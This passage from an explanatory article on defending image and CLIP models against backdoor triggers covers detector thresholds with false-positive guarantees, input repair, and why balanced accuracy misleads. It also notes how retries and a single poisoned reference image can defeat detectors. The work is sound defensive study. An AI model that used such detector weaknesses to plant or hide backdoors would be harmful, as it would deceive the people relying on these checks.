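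A defender with plenty of data can discard many clean images along with the poisoned ones. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) removed the 10% most outlying examples from a collection of captioned images and retrained the model. Attack success fell below 1% for most triggers, with little effect on accuracy. For a patch trigger, removing 1% was enough.

### Refused inputs cost more

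Once a model is in use, each false alarm matters individually, so a false-positive rate that is trivial for cleaning a training set can make a passport gate unusable. If the gate checks 100,000 travellers and one of them wears a trigger, a false-positive rate of 2.3% means the gate refuses about 2,300 innocent people.

The effect of a miss also depends on where the detector is used. Poisoned images left in a training set have a combined effect, and below some number they have none. When the detector screens inputs to a trained model, each missed image is a successful attack, provided the backdoor responds. The attacker can also try again. If each new image has an independent 1.5% chance of passing the detector, 46 attempts give an even chance that at least one passes.

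Instead of refusing flagged inputs, a system could send them to a person or try to repair them. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) tries to repair them by estimating which direction the trigger adds in the network's internal features and using that direction to undo the trigger's effect. With a BadNets trigger on CIFAR-10, the network classified 86.2% of triggered images correctly by the tenth image processed. This fell to 83.2% when 10% of the flagged images were clean, and to 79.0% when 20% were. A repair method would face much harder conditions than these tests, because 70% of the flagged images are clean in the worked example and nearly all would be at a real gate.

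### A threshold with a guarantee

The defender can set the threshold without knowing anything about the trigger, because the false-positive rate depends only on clean images. Xian, Wang and colleagues, in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2023, give a procedure that works with any continuous score:

1. Collect n clean images from the same source as the future inputs, and compute their scores.
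2. Choose the highest acceptable false-positive rate, α, and an acceptable chance, δ, that the true rate turns out higher.
3. Set the threshold so that a share 1 − α + √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) of the clean scores lies at or below it.
4. Flag every new input that scores above the threshold.

The square root is a safety margin for chance variation in which clean images are sampled. With 1,000 clean images and δ = 5%, it is 0.043. To guarantee a false-positive rate of at most 5%, the defender must therefore set the threshold above 99.3% of the clean scores, so that seven of the 1,000 images exceed it.

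The margin also limits how low a guarantee the procedure can give, since α has to be larger than the margin. With the paper's default of 1,000 images, no guarantee below 4.3% is possible. A guarantee of 1% would take more than 18,000 clean images.

The margin is so wide because it holds for all thresholds at once, and the defender uses only one. Counting gives a tighter result. If the defender sets the threshold at the highest of n clean scores, the true false-positive rate exceeds α only if all n images happened to avoid the top fraction α of the distribution, which has probability (1 − α)ⁿ. For α = 1%, that drops below 5% at 299 images. The lowest rates that a defender can guarantee with 95% confidence are:

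| Clean images | Published formula | Threshold at the highest clean score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 4.3% | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 1.4% | 0.03% |

With more images than the minimum, the defender can lower the threshold and catch more triggers. Given 1,000 clean images, the same counting argument allows four of them above the threshold for a 1% guarantee. For a 5% guarantee it allows 38, while the published formula allows seven.

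Xian and colleagues point out that nothing can be proved about the detection rate without assumptions about the trigger. Their score measures how far an input's internal features lie from those of clean images, after an approximate whitening. On German traffic signs, its AUC was 0.99 for several attacks but 0.71 for one designed to be hard to separate. If the scores of clean and triggered images follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.71 means that a threshold that flags 1% of clean images catches about 6% of triggered ones.

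### What breaks the guarantee

The guarantee assumes that future clean inputs come from the same distribution as the clean images used to set the threshold. When the source changes, the guarantee no longer holds. The CIFAR-10 detector, for example, flagged 63% of clean German signs. The defender then has to collect new clean images and reset the threshold. If a detector set to flag 1% of clean inputs suddenly starts flagging 20% of inputs, either an attack is under way or the inputs have changed.

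Scores from the detector's training images are also unsuitable for setting the threshold, because the detector has already fitted those images and tends to score them as cleaner than new ones.

The supposedly clean images may also include poisoned ones. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, gave the 2021 frequency detector a base set of 100 CIFAR-10 images. It caught 99.95% of BadNets images when the whole set was clean, but only 3.11% when one of the 100 was poisoned. A threshold set at the highest clean score is just as fragile, because if one poisoned image scores higher, its score becomes the threshold. If the defender has 1,000 images and allows four above the threshold, a single poisoned image moves the threshold up by only one place in the ranking. This is a good reason to collect more than the minimum of 299 images.

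Finally, the guarantee covers the average false-positive rate over all clean inputs, not the rate within each group. On a dataset with 100 equally sized classes, a detector could flag every image of one class and still have a false-positive rate of 1%. A defender who wants a 1% guarantee for every class has to check each one separately, which requires a few hundred clean images per class. The choice of clean images also affected Han and colleagues' detector, which wrongly removed about 200 images when its clean references covered all classes evenly and 1,500 to 2,200 when they were drawn without regard to class.

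### The price hidden in balanced accuracy

Many studies report accuracy on a test set that is half clean and half poisoned. This is the same as balanced accuracy, and detectors with very different error rates can get nearly the same score. For the blended trigger, the 2021 pixel detectors scored 64.5% on CIFAR-10 and 62.3% on faces. In a dataset of 50,000 images with 500 poisoned, a detector with the CIFAR-10 detection and false positive rates would miss about 345 poisoned images and remove 920 clean ones. With the rates for faces, it would miss 41 and remove 33,300.

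Choosing the threshold with the best balanced accuracy also fixes a price for mistakes. The total cost of a detector's errors, per image, is

p(1 − D) × cost of a miss + (1 − p)F × cost of a false alarm

Maximising balanced accuracy means minimising (1 − D) + F, where D is the detection rate and F is the false-positive rate. This gives the same threshold as minimising total expected harm only if missing a poisoned image is (1 − p)/p times as harmful as discarding a clean one, where p is the fraction of images that are poisoned. At 1% poisoning, one missed image counts as much as 99 discarded clean ones. At 0.1%, the ratio rises to 999, although the harm done by either mistake may not have changed.

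A defender does better to choose the false-positive rate first, based on how many clean images they can lose, and then compare detection rates at that rate. Xian and colleagues state the goal this way, as the highest detection rate for a false-positive rate of at most α, although they compare detectors mainly by AUC. For cleaning a large training set, a rate of 1% or even 5% is acceptable if the losses are spread across classes. For screening inputs, even 0.1% may be too high, and testing a detector at that rate takes many clean images, because 10,000 would produce only about ten false alarms.
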